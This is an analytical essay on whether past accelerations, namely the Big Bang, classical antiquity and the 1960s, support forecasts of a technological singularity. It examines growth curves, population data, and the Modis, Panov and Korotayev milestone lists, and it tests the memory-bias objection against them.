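# Past accelerations in history and the case for a future singularity: the Big Bang, classical antiquity and the 1960s

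## What does it mean to say that change has sped up?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical surge of technological change so strong that human life would no longer resemble what came before. Sandberg's Oxford University survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which could then design even better ones. AI has been the usual candidate for the cause since then.

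Some writers support the forecast of a singularity by arguing that change has already sped up several times, so another speed-up would have precedents. The first particles and atomic nuclei formed within a few minutes of the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago. In classical antiquity, roughly 800 BC to AD 500, philosophy, mathematical proof and very large empires developed in the Mediterranean world. In the 1960s, people travelled into space and landed on the Moon, and world population grew by a higher percentage than in any other decade on record. Whether these episodes were accelerations, and what they imply about the future, depends on what one measures.

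### Amounts, growth rates and accelerations

World population is a good first example, because statisticians have counted people more carefully than most things that grow. One can track the number of people alive, the number added each year, or the growth rate, which is the yearly addition as a percentage of the total. The growth rate determines how many years the population would take to double if the rate stayed constant, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% interest a year and doubles in about 70 years.

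The population figures below are United Nations estimates, with a projection for 2025, from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The doubling times follow from the growth rates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Added that year (millions) | Growth rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2,493 | 43.3 | 1.74% | 40 years |
| 1963 | 3,193 | 72.9 | 2.28% | 30 years |
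| 1990 | 5,328 | 93.7 | 1.76% | 39 years |
| 2025 | 8,232 | 69.3 | 0.84% | 82 years |

An acceleration is a rise in a rate of change, and the table gives two rates for population: the number of people added each year and the percentage growth rate. Both rose between 1950 and 1963. Between 1963 and 1990 the yearly addition kept rising while the growth rate fell, so population growth sped up by the first measure and slowed down by the second, and both descriptions are correct. This can happen because the same growth rate adds more people to a larger population. The growth rate was almost the same in 1950 and 1990, but the population was twice as large in 1990, so twice as many people were added.

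The series therefore has several turning points. The growth rate peaked in 1963, the yearly addition peaked in 1990, and the UN expects the population itself to peak in 2084. World Bank data give the same first two dates. The highest rate in FRED's *Population Growth for World* is 2.12%, for 1963, and the totals in FRED's *Population, Total for World* imply that the largest addition was 91.6 million, between 1989 and 1990. One shouldn't rely too much on the exact years, though. The World Bank's rate was still 2.10% in 1971, so 1963 is only the highest point of a plateau.

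### Three growth curves

Most arguments about long-run growth rest on three formulas. In each, N is the quantity, t is time, and dN/dt is the amount added per year at a given moment.

Exponential growth follows dN/dt = rN, where the growth rate r is constant. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting amount. The amount added each year increases only because N does. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. If that growth continued indefinitely, the economy would eventually exceed any given size, but it would still be finite on any particular date.

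Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K: dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). The growth rate starts near r and falls towards zero as N approaches K. The solution is N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where the midpoint, m, is the date when N reaches half the ceiling. When N is far below the ceiling, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, so the curve is nearly exponential.

A quantity N grows hyperbolically when dN/dt = N²/C, with C constant. Its proportional growth rate is N/C, so the rate rises in proportion to the quantity. The solution is N = C/(s − t), which divides by zero at the date s, the singularity in the mathematical sense. With 100 years to go, the quantity grows at 1% a year, with 50 years to go at 2%, and with 10 years to go at 10%. It doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so it doubles once in the first 50 years, again in the next 25, and again in the next 12.5. Continued without end,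 these intervals add up to exactly 100 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times within the century.

The exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves have closely related equations. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, obtains the logistic equation by subtracting a term in N² from the exponential one. Adding that term instead produces a curve that begins as an exponential and ends as a hyperbola. The sign is negative if size hinders further growth, for example by using up land, and positive if size helps it, for example because more people have more ideas.

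World population has at times grown much more like a hyperbola than an exponential. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the population took nearly seven centuries to double from 0.25 billion to 0.5 billion, but 37 years to double from 2.5 billion to 5 billion.

Graph paper helps tell the curves apart. On ordinary paper, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On the vertical axis of semi-logarithmic paper, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100. The slope of a line is then the growth rate. Log-log paper uses this scale on both axes, and for a hyperbola the horizontal axis has to show the time left until s.

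| Curve | Growth rate | Ordinary paper | Semi-log paper | Log-log paper, against time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | steepens steadily | straight line | flattens as the date nears |
| Hyperbolic | rises with N | long and low, then almost vertical | bends upwards | straight line |
| Logistic | falls as N rises | S-shape | straight, then level | flattens as the date nears |

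To make a log-log plot, one must first choose the date s. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko reports that they got powers of the remaining time of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, where a simple hyperbola has exactly 1. Because the plot can accommodate all three dates, it is a poor way to find the right one. Yakovenko instead plots 1/N against ordinary time, which turns a hyperbola into a falling straight line that reaches zero at s.

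*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) uses the same plot to show that hyperbolic growth has no transition from slow to fast. Plotted as 1/N, the hyperbola is a single straight line. On ordinary axes it is often misread because it seems to have a slow part and a fast part, and historians look for the event that links them. Nielsen's reading of the population data is open to dispute, but any hyperbola becomes a straight line when plotted this way.

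Growth can also be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic, because a growth rate can rise for ever without reaching infinity on any date. Sandberg describes two equations from the roboticist Hans Moravec that show how small a change can produce a singularity. If knowledge X grows as (1 + log X)X, it follows a double exponential and always stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, X has a true singularity. When both start at 1, the double exponential is ahead after one unit of time, at about 5.6 against 4.7, but the second curve becomes infinite less than 0.6 units later. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for a future singularity, even when the growth rate really has been rising.

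### Two senses of "inflection point"

In mathematics, an inflection point is "a point on a curve at which the concavity changes" (MathWorld's *Inflection Point*). A growth curve stops steepening there and starts to flatten, or the reverse. The logistic curve has exactly one, at its midpoint, where the yearly additions are largest. Exponential curves and hyperbolas approaching a singularity have none.

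In business and journalism, "inflection point" loosely means any sharp bend, usually an upward one. People who use it this way generally mean that rapid change is about to begin. That is nearly the opposite of the strict meaning on a logistic curve, where the inflection point is where the additions start to shrink.

Steady growth can appear to have an inflection point, in the loose sense, when it has none. A century of 3% growth plotted on ordinary paper seems to take off near the right-hand edge. If the plot covers two centuries and the vertical axis is rescaled to fit, the apparent take-off moves a hundred years later. On semi-log paper it disappears. A real break, meaning a lasting change that the earlier pattern did not predict, should still be visible on semi-log paper. For example, if growth switches from a steady 1% to a steady 3%, the semi-log plot has a visible kink at the switch.

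Strict inflection points also depend on the type of graph paper. World population has an inflection point around 1990 on ordinary paper, where the slope is the yearly addition, and around 1963 on semi-log paper, where the slope is the growth rate. A logistic curve has no inflection point on semi-log paper, because its growth rate falls from the start. Population growth rates rose for centuries before the 1960s, so a single logistic curve cannot describe the whole history of population, even if the last hundred years look S-shaped.

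### What "singularity" means

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and individual authors often use several of them. Some concern machines, such as Good's intelligence explosion. Four are most relevant to arguments from past accelerations.

Infinite growth is the literal version, in which progress in some field becomes infinite on a finite date. Sandberg doubts that many people believe it. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen used its absurdity to test their model, in which knowledge grows in proportion to some power of existing knowledge. Any power above 1 leads to infinite knowledge in finite time, so they rejected all such powers. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists treat as signs of where the theory stops applying. A growth formula could likewise be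 accurate for centuries and fail only near the date when it predicts infinity. Johansen and Sornette take a similar view, that such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

"Singularity" can also mean the transition itself, a jump to a new form of organisation. Biology offers models for this, such as the point at which single cells combined into bodies. The jump need not involve infinity or even acceleration. Machine ability could improve at a constant pace from a very low base and still cause an upheaval in the short time it took to pass through the human range. Singularities in this sense could also have happened before. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with fast changeovers between them, and his is the only model in Sandberg's survey that has several singularities in the past.

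The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularized the term "singularity", emphasized that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own would do, much as animals cannot foresee human affairs. Sandberg judges that historical data can probably neither support nor refute this version of the singularity, and says the same of the intelligence explosion. I think this seriously limits the whole argument from precedent, because growth curves provide the least evidence about the versions of the singularity that people find most alarming.

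Finally, the singularity can be the midpoint of an S-curve. If there is only a finite amount of useful knowledge to discover, knowledge grows logistically, and the singularity is the short period in which a species goes from almost no technology to nearly all possible technology. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who fits such curves to lists of historical milestones, takes this view. Change is fastest at the midpoint and slows afterwards, so a person could accept every past acceleration on the list and still expect change to slow next.

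### The claim under test

The claim is that a future singularity will bend the existing trend, and that past accelerations make this more believable. Whether a singularity would bend the trend depends on the curve growth has been following. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so a singularity would break the trend by raising that rate. If growth is hyperbolic, the rate is already rising, and a singularity, or at least the approach to one, would continue the trend.

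The answer depends on the period considered, as an exchange under Felten's post on the Princeton CITP blog shows. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano granted that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, and that growth rates cannot rise forever. He asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity even though nothing would become infinite.

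Such a surge would therefore be a break from the trend since 1950. Over ten thousand years it looks more like a return to the earlier pattern, though Sandberg notes that population, at least, has departed from the hyperbola since 1970.

The second half of the claim requires the past episodes to have been breaks in trend themselves. Growth that follows a single hyperbolic curve may be spectacular, but it is no precedent for a break. The Big Bang, antiquity or the 1960s counts as a break only if some measurable rate rose and stayed higher, and the earlier pattern did not predict this.

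## How are turning points chosen from lists of great events?

No ordinary statistical series runs from the Big Bang to the 1960s, because for most of that time there were no people or economies to count. Writers who want to put the Big Bang, classical antiquity and the 1960s on one scale use milestone lists, which are dated lists of the events an author judges most important in cosmic, biological or human history. They then look at the rate of events, which in this section means milestones per year. If milestones come every thousand years in one period and every hundred years in a later one, the rate has risen tenfold.

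Much of the debate goes back to one list by Theodore Modis, a forecaster who expects change to follow an S-curve. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who did most to popularize the singularity, used the same list to argue that change will keep speeding up.

### How Modis made the list

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for other people's lists and ended up with thirteen, including his own. The longest was the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year and has 47 events. Others came from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and a symposium on the history of life. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent a list without dates, and Modis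 added the dates. Only Modis and Boyer had set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The other lists had different purposes, but Modis treated the events in them as answers to the same question.

The lists contain 302 dates. Authors often disagree about the same event (their dates for the Big Bang run from 13 to 20 billion years ago), so Modis sorted the dates into time buckets and looked for clusters. The buckets are wider further back in time, and he chose their widths so that each held one cluster. The peak of each cluster became the date of one of 28 "canonical" milestones. Most milestones combine several events and have an average date. No. 24, for example, combines the Renaissance, the printing press, the European discovery of America and the scientific method, and is dated 539 years before 2000.

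The widening buckets probably account for some of the list's regularity. They tend to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale of age, so each gap is shorter than the last by a similar factor. Modis defends his choice of widths by saying that the right ones became obvious once he had plotted the 302 dates on ordinary scales.

He then needed a number for the change each milestone brought. He wanted to measure complexity, but there is no agreed way to do that, so he started from a definition of importance:

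importance = change × time to the next milestone

Modis assumed that a milestone matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer before the next milestone. He also assumed that all the milestones are about equally important, because a list of only the greatest events leaves little room for variation. The change each milestone brings is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. A milestone followed by a 100-year gap counts for ten times as much change as one followed by a 1,000-year gap.

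"Change" in this sense depends entirely on how soon the next milestone arrives. The list has 5.5 billion years between the Big Bang and the origin of the Milky Way, but 45 years between the discovery of DNA's structure and the Internet. By Modis's formula, the cluster of events around DNA therefore produced about 120 million times as much change as the Big Bang, which is hard to accept if "change" has its usual meaning. The formula measures how closely the milestones are spaced, and it relies on the assumption that spacing is a good proxy for change, which the data cannot test.

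### How well the lists support the three candidates

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) prints the full list, which includes the Big Bang and classical antiquity but has no milestone for the 1960s. The Big Bang is No. 1, at 15.5 billion years ago. No. 22 covers democracy, city states, the Greeks and Buddha, at 2,437 years before 2000, or about 440 BC. The closest milestone to the 1960s is No. 27, at about 1950, which combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Moon landing does not appear on the list.

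The thirteen source lists support these entries unevenly. Six include the Big Bang. Only three include any event from classical antiquity: Sagan's, Modis's own, and one by the astronomer Jean Heidmann, who included Eratosthenes' measurement of the Earth. Most of the others deal with the evolution of life or of human ancestors and have little or nothing on recorded history.

The evidence for the milestones is weakest in the twentieth century. According to Modis, Sagan's was the only outside list to cover it, and its calendar format lumped modern events together at "0 years ago". Modis said he included his own list partly to fill this gap. The 1950 milestone therefore depends on one person's judgement and a round number. This weakens the forecasts too, because the last few milestones largely determine whether the curve seems to be levelling off.

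### From Kurzweil's chart to a formula

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil presented several lists in charts called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. On log-log scales the points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from billions of years to a few years. One chart uses Modis's canonical milestones without the Big Bang. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential and expected a singularity in 2045.

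The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a similar analysis in Moscow in 2003, without knowing of Modis's work. His list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", starting with the origin of life about 4 billion years ago, so it leaves out the Big Bang. It includes an "information revolution" in 1950 and the Axial Age, the period around 800–500 BC when thinkers such as Socrates and Buddha appeared. Panov plotted revolutions per year instead of years per revolution, which turns Kurzweil's falling line into a rising one. He found that each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before.

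Andrey Korotayev works on big history, a field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as one subject. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's method to the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used. A later version of the paper, Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, gives the calculation in detail. He first converted each gap into a rate. He then looked for the singularity date s that would let a curve of the form rate = C/(s − t)^β fit best, where t is the calendar year. The best date was 2029, with C = 2.054 and β = 1.003. Since β is almost exactly 1, the formula simplifies to a hyperbola:

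rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

The gap after a milestone is 1 divided by the rate, so each gap takes up about half the time left until 2029. Milestones occur about once every thousand years when 2,000 years are left, and about once a century when 200 years are left. The gaps shrink to zero in 2029.

Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, since exponential growth never becomes infinite. Modis also called his curve exponential, but he plotted change against the number of the milestone (1, 2, 3 and so on) instead of the calendar year. If change grows exponentially with the milestone number, each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, so change follows a hyperbola when plotted against the calendar year. Modis's curve is therefore the same kind as Korotayev's, and it too has a singularity.

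The fit looks extremely good, with an R² (the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for) of 0.999. But the rates on Modis's list rise more than a hundred million-fold between the origin of the Milky Way and 1950, and over a range that large, a curve can miss individual points by 20% or 30% and still have an R² close to 1. The result is good evidence that the gaps on the list shrink roughly in proportion to the time left before the singularity, but much weaker evidence for an exact date. Modis's exponential reaches infinity around 2022, although it uses nearly the same data as Korotayev's fit. Panov calculated 2004 from his own list, while Korotayev gets 2027 from the same list.

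I find the agreement between the two lists more impressive than the R². Korotayev's best curve for Panov's list is 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, very close to the curve for Modis's list. Panov and Modis had no sources in common, and most of Panov's were Russian. Korotayev had doubted many of the milestones and their dates, and says he started to take the lists seriously only after seeing this result. But the lists are not fully independent, because both men drew on the same standard account of the past, with the Cambrian explosion, agriculture, writing, the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution. Both may also remember recent events better.

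### Do the three candidates stand out?

On a milestone list, a break in the trend should appear as a rate that rises well above the curve and stays there.

The Greek milestone, for example, is 2,437 years before 2000, and the next one, which combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, is 1,440 years before 2000. The gap is 997 years, so the observed rate is 1/997, or 0.0010 a year. The time from the Greek milestone to 2029 is 2,437 + 29 = 2,466 years, so the formula gives a predicted rate of 2.054/2,466, or 0.0008 a year. The observed rate is 1.2 times the predicted one. The table gives the same calculation for all three candidates.

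| Milestone | Gap to the next | Observed rate per year | Rate from the formula | Observed ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bang (no. 1) | 5.5 billion years | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.37 |
| Greeks, democracy, Buddha (no. 22) | 997 years | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 1.20 |
| DNA, transistor, Sputnik (no. 27) | 45 years | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.85 |

For the other 24 milestones that have a gap after them, the last column would run from 0.65 (the first stone tools) to 1.28 (the first mammals). Antiquity and 1950 are well inside that range. The Big Bang is slightly above it, but it was not part of the data that Korotayev fitted, and its position depends on doubtful dates. Using the modern age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, and leaving the Milky Way at 10 billion raises the ratio to about 1.8. The first item on a list also cannot be shown to be an acceleration, because there is no earlier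 rate to compare it with. In addition, the "Big Bang" entry combines everything that happened in the first moments of the universe, when by other counts change was fastest and then slowed down.

The rate rose about 2.5-fold from the milestone for writing and the wheel to the Greek one, where the formula predicts a doubling. By this measure there was an acceleration in antiquity, but the curve already accounts for most of it. The rate then rose only about 10% by the next milestone, which put it back below the curve. From the milestone of 1900 to the one around 1950, it rose about 1.1-fold, less than the 1.6-fold that the formula predicts. Similarly, in Panov's list the Axial Age is about 30% above his curve, and 1950 is almost exactly on it.

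So neither list shows a break at any of the three candidates. This is only a rough test, because a list with one rate for a period of 997 years cannot show a burst of change that lasted a century or two. The result also depends on which events count, since adding or removing a single milestone can create or remove an apparent acceleration. On Modis's personal list of 25 milestones, the one that went into the pool of thirteen, the Greeks come 2,500 years ago and Christianity 2,000 years ago. That 500-year gap gives a rate about 2.5 times the formula's, so antiquity would stand out clearly.

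Modis thought that the rate had risen in steps, and drew seven small S-curves through the data to show them. The curves are steepest at star formation, multicellular life, walking on two legs and the first stone tools, the domestication of fire, rock art, writing and the wheel, and the steam engine. None of the three candidates is among them. Antiquity falls between the "civilization" step, which was nearly complete 5,000 years ago, and the "scientific" step, which began with the Renaissance. Modis wrote that complexity grew at a high but fairly constant rate in the twentieth century, and that the main scientific acceleration had come earlier, around the steam engine. He drew the curves by eye because there were too few points for a proper fit, so they are suggestive at best, but they do show that he did not see the three candidates as the main accelerations in his list.

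### Testing the forecasts

A curve fitted to the past gaps between milestones also gives a date for the next one, which one can check. In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to the change per milestone, an exponential and the slope of a logistic curve. The logistic slope, which rises to a peak and then declines, fitted slightly better, with a confidence level of 70% compared with 30% for the exponential. It peaked around 1990.

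That was a weak basis for choosing between a singularity and a slowdown. The two curves are almost identical for most of cosmic history and separate only near the end, where the milestones came mainly from Modis himself. The midpoint also depends on the list. When Modis tried the method on 13 events chosen by Richard Coren, he got a midpoint around 1860 instead of 1990. He considered this exceptionally good agreement, which is fair on the scale of the universe, but a difference of 130 years is far too large for judging whether change is about to slow down.

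The exponential and logistic fits in Modis's 2012 chapter gave very different forecasts. The exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would be six days apart, and less than a year later change would be infinite. The logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033 and the following one in 2078. Modis saw no candidate for a new milestone by 2012 and thought 2033 more plausible.

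In a 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis pointed out that three milestones were overdue on the exponential trend, and took this as support for the logistic one. By 2022, five were overdue. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis wrote that nothing in the previous 25 years had been like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He kept the forecast of 2033 and suggested that the next milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields.

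The missing milestones were evidence against that exponential fit, but little evidence for the logistic one. The last two gaps on the list had been 50 and 45 years, so someone who expected another gap of that length would also have predicted no milestone before the 2040s. Support for the logistic curve in particular would require the gaps to get longer again.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) named AI as the next milestone, comparable to the Internet, and dated it to 2023, earlier than expected. He also rebuilt the list to cover only human history, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire onwards, based on 128 events. The sources include Sagan, Boyer, a list by Modis and a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. The new logistic fit puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

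The gap between the Internet (1995) and AI (2023) is 28 years, which can be compared with the gap each curve predicted in advance. Putting 1995 into Korotayev's formula gives its predicted gap.

| Curve | Predicted gap after 1995 | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 13 years | 2009 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 17 years | 2012 |
| Modis's logistic | 38 years | 2033 |
| Observed, if AI is the milestone | 28 years | 2023 |

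The exponential did worst. It predicted five milestones by 2021, but none occurred, and its singularity date has passed. Korotayev's formula also overestimates the recent rate. With a gap of 28 years, the rate after the Internet is about 0.6 of what the formula gives, further below the curve than at any earlier milestone. This would not surprise Korotayev, who never expected the rate to become infinite. He takes the date of 2029 as a sign that the long acceleration is ending, and thinks the slowdown began some decades ago.

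The logistic forecast was closer, but it still underestimated how soon the next milestone would come. AI arrived ten years early, after the shortest gap on the list. By Modis's own formula, the Internet therefore brought more change than he had expected, because a milestone's value depends on how soon the next one follows. The 2002 fit put the peak almost exactly at the Internet, then the latest milestone, and the 2025 fit put it close to AI, which is now the latest. Both fits placed the peak of change at about the time Modis made them, with the decline still to come.

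Modis made the forecasts and later chose the events that tested them, so the test was never very strict. In the 2012 chapter, he recalled being told to include Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he doubted that people would remember it in a thousand years. The 2025 list dates milestone 14, "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", to 2023, although social media was in wide use long before then. If Modis had given social media its own milestone in the late 2000s, the exponential forecast of 2009 would have looked like a success. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, keeps AI as the latest milestone and about 2050 as the date of the next, but describes the method as a heuristic indicator and not a precise measure.

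The 2025 paper gives no new exponential fit, but a rough one can be made from the new list. The gaps run from 400,000 years down to 28, and each is on average about 0.45 times as long as the one before. If that continues, the next gap will be about 13 years and the next milestone will come around 2036, or around 2039 if only the last four steps are used. The logistic fit puts the next milestone around 2050, after a gap of 27 to 29 years, roughly the same as the last one. A major milestone in the late 2030s would therefore count against the new logistic forecast. The slowdown it predicts would not show up in the list until the second half of the century, because the gaps become clearly longer only after the 2050 milestone.

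## Could the pattern in these lists come from how we remember the past?

People know more about recent events than distant ones, so anyone who lists the turning points of history will probably include more from recent times. The gaps between milestones would then shrink towards the present even if important events had always happened equally often. If so, the rising number of milestones per year mostly reflects what the compilers knew and is little evidence that history has sped up.

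### How memory can produce a hyperbola

Suppose that in the year 2000 someone lists events from 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 years ago, and keeps halving. The event after one that happened T years ago happened T/2 years ago, so the gap between them is also T/2. The rate is 1 divided by the gap:

rate = 1/(T/2) = 2/T

This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2000, the year the compiler made the list. Its constant is 2, and the constants in Korotayev's best-fitting curves for the lists of Modis and Panov are 2.054 and 1.886. Modis's list also comes close to the halving rule. For its milestones up to 1950, the median ratio of a milestone's age to that of the one before it is 0.49, counting back from 2000.

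A list of events can show acceleration even if the pace of history never changes. If exactly one event worth listing happened every year, there would be 5,000 to choose from between 10,000 and 5,000 years ago, and 50 between 100 and 50 years ago. If the compiler picked one from each period, the rate of events on the list would rise a hundredfold.

The constant mostly depends on how many milestones the author chooses. If each milestone is k times as old as the last, the gap after a milestone of age T is (1 − k)T and the constant is 1/(1 − k). If milestones are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between the origin of life and 1950, a list of 20 has a constant of about 1.6 and a list of 30 about 2.1. Panov chose 20 milestones and Modis 28, so their constants were unlikely to differ much.

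A strict halving list made in 2000 also has exactly one event from 3,000 to 1,500 years ago (1000 BC to AD 500) and exactly one from 70 to 35 years ago (1930 to 1965). Classical antiquity and the mid-twentieth century would therefore each get a milestone whether or not anything sped up then.

### Who has raised the objection

Modis raised this possibility about his own list in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, headed "Playing the Devil's Advocate", where he asked whether there might be no large-scale acceleration at all. Society remembers fewer events the further back one looks, and he thought that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". The apparent singularity would then have nothing to do with 2045 or any other date, and people in von Neumann's time would have felt just as close to one. His own forecast of a slowdown would also lose its basis,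 since he fitted it to the same list, but Modis didn't draw that conclusion.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a fuller version in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He first made a halving list, counting back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to spread out of Africa about 41,000 years, or 512 lifetimes, before 2040. The Greeks come at 32 lifetimes, around 520 BC. He put the first spacecraft, the first commercial computers and the peak of the population explosion at one lifetime, in 1960. He claimed the dates were right to within about 10%.

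Schmidhuber then explained why readers should distrust the list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to live to see the singularity, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him and ignored others. A historian in 1525 could have made a similar list, with European printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage to America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps had kept halving, they would have shrunk to zero around 1540. The historian would also have had in mind other recent events that seemed important then but hardly anyone remembers now.

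Schmidhuber proposed that people give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets as much memory as the period from two to four lifetimes ago, although it is twice as long. If a list has one milestone per period, the gaps between milestones halve toward the present. He asked whether this could be true of both personal memory and a society's history books, but had no measurements of either. He added that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporaries, so they could easily share the bias.

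Other critics started from Kurzweil's charts. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that one chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more general argument in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that the singularity always appears to be happening now on a log-log chart that counts time back from the present, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that it was happening then.

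Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that extending a line on a log-log chart like this is invalid. He said his charts of milestones showed only that change had sped up in the past, and his forecasts came from other charts with an ordinary time axis. That is a fair answer to Drum, but it assumes the past acceleration that Modis and Schmidhuber had questioned.

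Kelly's argument overstates the effect of the log-log axes. If milestones had come every thousand years throughout history, the gaps would form a flat line on a log-log chart, with no singularity. The axes alone can't create an acceleration, so the choice of events must also contribute. Whether Franklin would have drawn the same line depends on which events he would have listed, and Kelly had no list from 1800.

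### Why the good fit doesn't settle it

Almost any list that covers such a huge range of ages would produce a very high R², so a value of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap after a milestone is also part of the time since that milestone, so the two axes of the graph share much of their data.

A high R² means little here, because a random list can get one too. If a list starts 10 billion years ago and each new milestone is a random fraction, between a quarter and three quarters, as old as the one before, it will typically reach the last century after 26 steps. Relative to the age of the milestone it starts from, one gap can be up to three times as long as another, yet the expected R² is about 0.997. The fit does rule out evenly spaced milestones, which would give a flat line. But it doesn't distinguish a real acceleration from one created by how we remember the past, because both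 give the same sloping line.

The choice of reference date matters too. On a perfect hyperbola, the rate multiplied by the time left until the singularity is the same for every milestone. The table shows this product for part of Modis's list, using three possible dates for the singularity.

| Milestone | Counting to 2000 | Counting to 2029 | Counting to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
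| Writing, the wheel | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Greeks, democracy, Buddha | 2.44 | 2.47 | 2.49 |
| Renaissance | 1.71 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Steam engine | 1.81 | 2.05 | 2.18 |
| Electricity, aeroplane (1900) | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.90 |
| DNA, transistor (1950) | 1.11 | 1.76 | 2.11 |

Moving the singularity date by a few decades barely affects the fit to the older milestones, so only the last few can determine the date. If the singularity is set at 2000, 1950 is the only recent milestone far out of line, because the next one came 45 years later and the halving rule gives 25. Refitting the curve without that gap moves the best date from 2029 to about 2005 and leaves the constant close to 2.

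Korotayev's date of 2029 therefore depends heavily on one interval at the end of the list. A compiler who hesitates to call very recent events milestones would produce a long final gap like this one. Other methods also gave dates near the compiler's own time. Panov's 2003 calculation gave 2004. Sergey Grinchenko's similar calculation in 2001 gave 1981, according to Korotayev in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*.

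Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also applied the method in the other direction, counting time forwards from the Big Bang and fitting the first few billion years of cosmic events. The rate of events falls in inverse proportion to the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. Nobody remembers the early universe, so ordinary forgetting can't explain that fit. But the fit shows that a near-perfect R² can come with either an acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the events and the date one counts from.

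### Korotayev's replies

Korotayev defends the lists mainly by arguing that Modis and Panov worked independently, used different sources, and produced quite different lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. The origin of life is the only entry with nearly the same name and date on both lists. Both have a milestone in 1950, but under entirely different names. Korotayev finds it remarkable that such different lists lead to nearly the same equation.

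Modis and Panov worked separately, which protects against copying but not against a shared bias. Both looked back from about the year 2000 and wanted a list that began billions of years ago and had at most a few dozen items. The weak match between the lists can also count against Korotayev. If a definite series of breakthroughs had driven evolution and history, two careful authors should have found mostly the same ones. If the spacing came from the authors instead, one would expect different events with the same spacing. Korotayev could answer that there were many real breakthroughs, that they became more frequent, and that each author picked a different sample. We can't tell from the lists alone which explanation is right.

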